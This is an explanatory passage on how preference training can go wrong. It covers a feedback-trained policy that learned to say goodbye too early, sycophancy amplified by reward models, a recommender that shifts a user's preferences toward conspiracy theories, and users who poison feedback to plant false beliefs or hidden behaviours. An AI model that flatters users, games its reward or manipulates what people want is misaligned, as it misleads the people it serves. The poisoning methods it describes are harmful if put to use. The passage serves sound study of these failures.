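| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy learned to say goodbye too early, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%.

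The heart predictor stayed fixed during this training. Refitting it might reduce the needless goodbyes, because users have little reason to reward them. However, Composer kept asking needless questions despite its users' irritation. Flattery is harder to correct this way, because users who are swayed by it may keep rewarding it.

### Can fixed comparisons also teach flattery?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a model can become more sycophantic without any live feedback. If people slightly prefer responses that agree with a user's false claim, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, agreeing gets 0.1 more reward than correcting the claim, and β is 0.1. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the trained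 model agrees about 40% of the time.

The researchers used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting responses. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Offline DPO doesn't avoid this problem, since under ideal conditions it reaches the same policy from the same comparisons. Online DPO could make it worse, because live feedback comes from users rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows in this setting, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. The conjecture is untested.

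They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 would bring agreement back to 20%. Detecting such agreement reliably is the hard part, because a policy can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Some sycophancy arises before any training on human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured it in 13 checkpoints from five model families, from initial pretraining to release. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Removing live feedback would therefore leave some deference in place.

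### When the system changes what people want

Sincere feedback can also mislead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. A recommender system can show them to him anyway, and he comes to want more. Bob rates the first recommendation at −100 under his original preferences, but each later one at +100 under his changed preferences. After three recommendations the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive does best by changing his preferences.

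Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Ignoring every preference that the system has caused would exclude legitimate changes too, because good teachers also change what people want. If the recommendations were lessons that a reluctant student came to value, the same numbers would describe successful teaching. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical description of a situation may not be enough to tell legitimate influence from manipulation, so someone has to judge which changes are acceptable.

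One possible standard is how the person's preferences would have changed without the system. This helps separate changes the system causes from those that would happen anyway, but developers can't directly observe the unaided change in someone who is already using the system. The standard also treats unaided change as the ideal, which would rule out much useful education or therapy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

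Offline DPO can't reward a model during training for changing people, because it trains on the preferences they had when they supplied the labels. The finished model may still change its users, and it will keep serving their old preferences even if they later change their minds for good reasons. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he supplied the labels, the model will act to keep him one. Collecting a new dataset for the next model may not help, because Bob may repeat the preferences that the last model encouraged.

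Online DPO would adopt Bob's new preferences sooner, whether they came from manipulation or learning. Giving old labels less weight, as NS-DPO does, would speed this up further.

### Users who poison the feedback

Some users may give false feedback on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) simulated an attacker who, like any user, can only write prompts and vote on the responses. They mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, mostly with KTO. When the attacker's votes made up 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%, while its general test scores barely changed.

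Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so a service with many honest users isn't necessarily safe.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. For invented facts, even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. Encouraging insecure programming habits was easier, succeeding in 60% of open-ended tasks, probably because the model could already write such code. With DPO, the reported effects on invented facts were 11% in two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

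Offline DPO doesn't prevent poisoning either. In *PoisonBench*, attacks planted a hidden behaviour by altering 3% of one fixed preference dataset and 5% of another. Developers can at least inspect a fixed dataset before training, and an attacker can't adjust the data after seeing the result. When online DPO uses users' votes, an attacker can try again in every round. A separate reward model might soften the effect of a few false labels, but Hillel and colleagues tested only methods without one.
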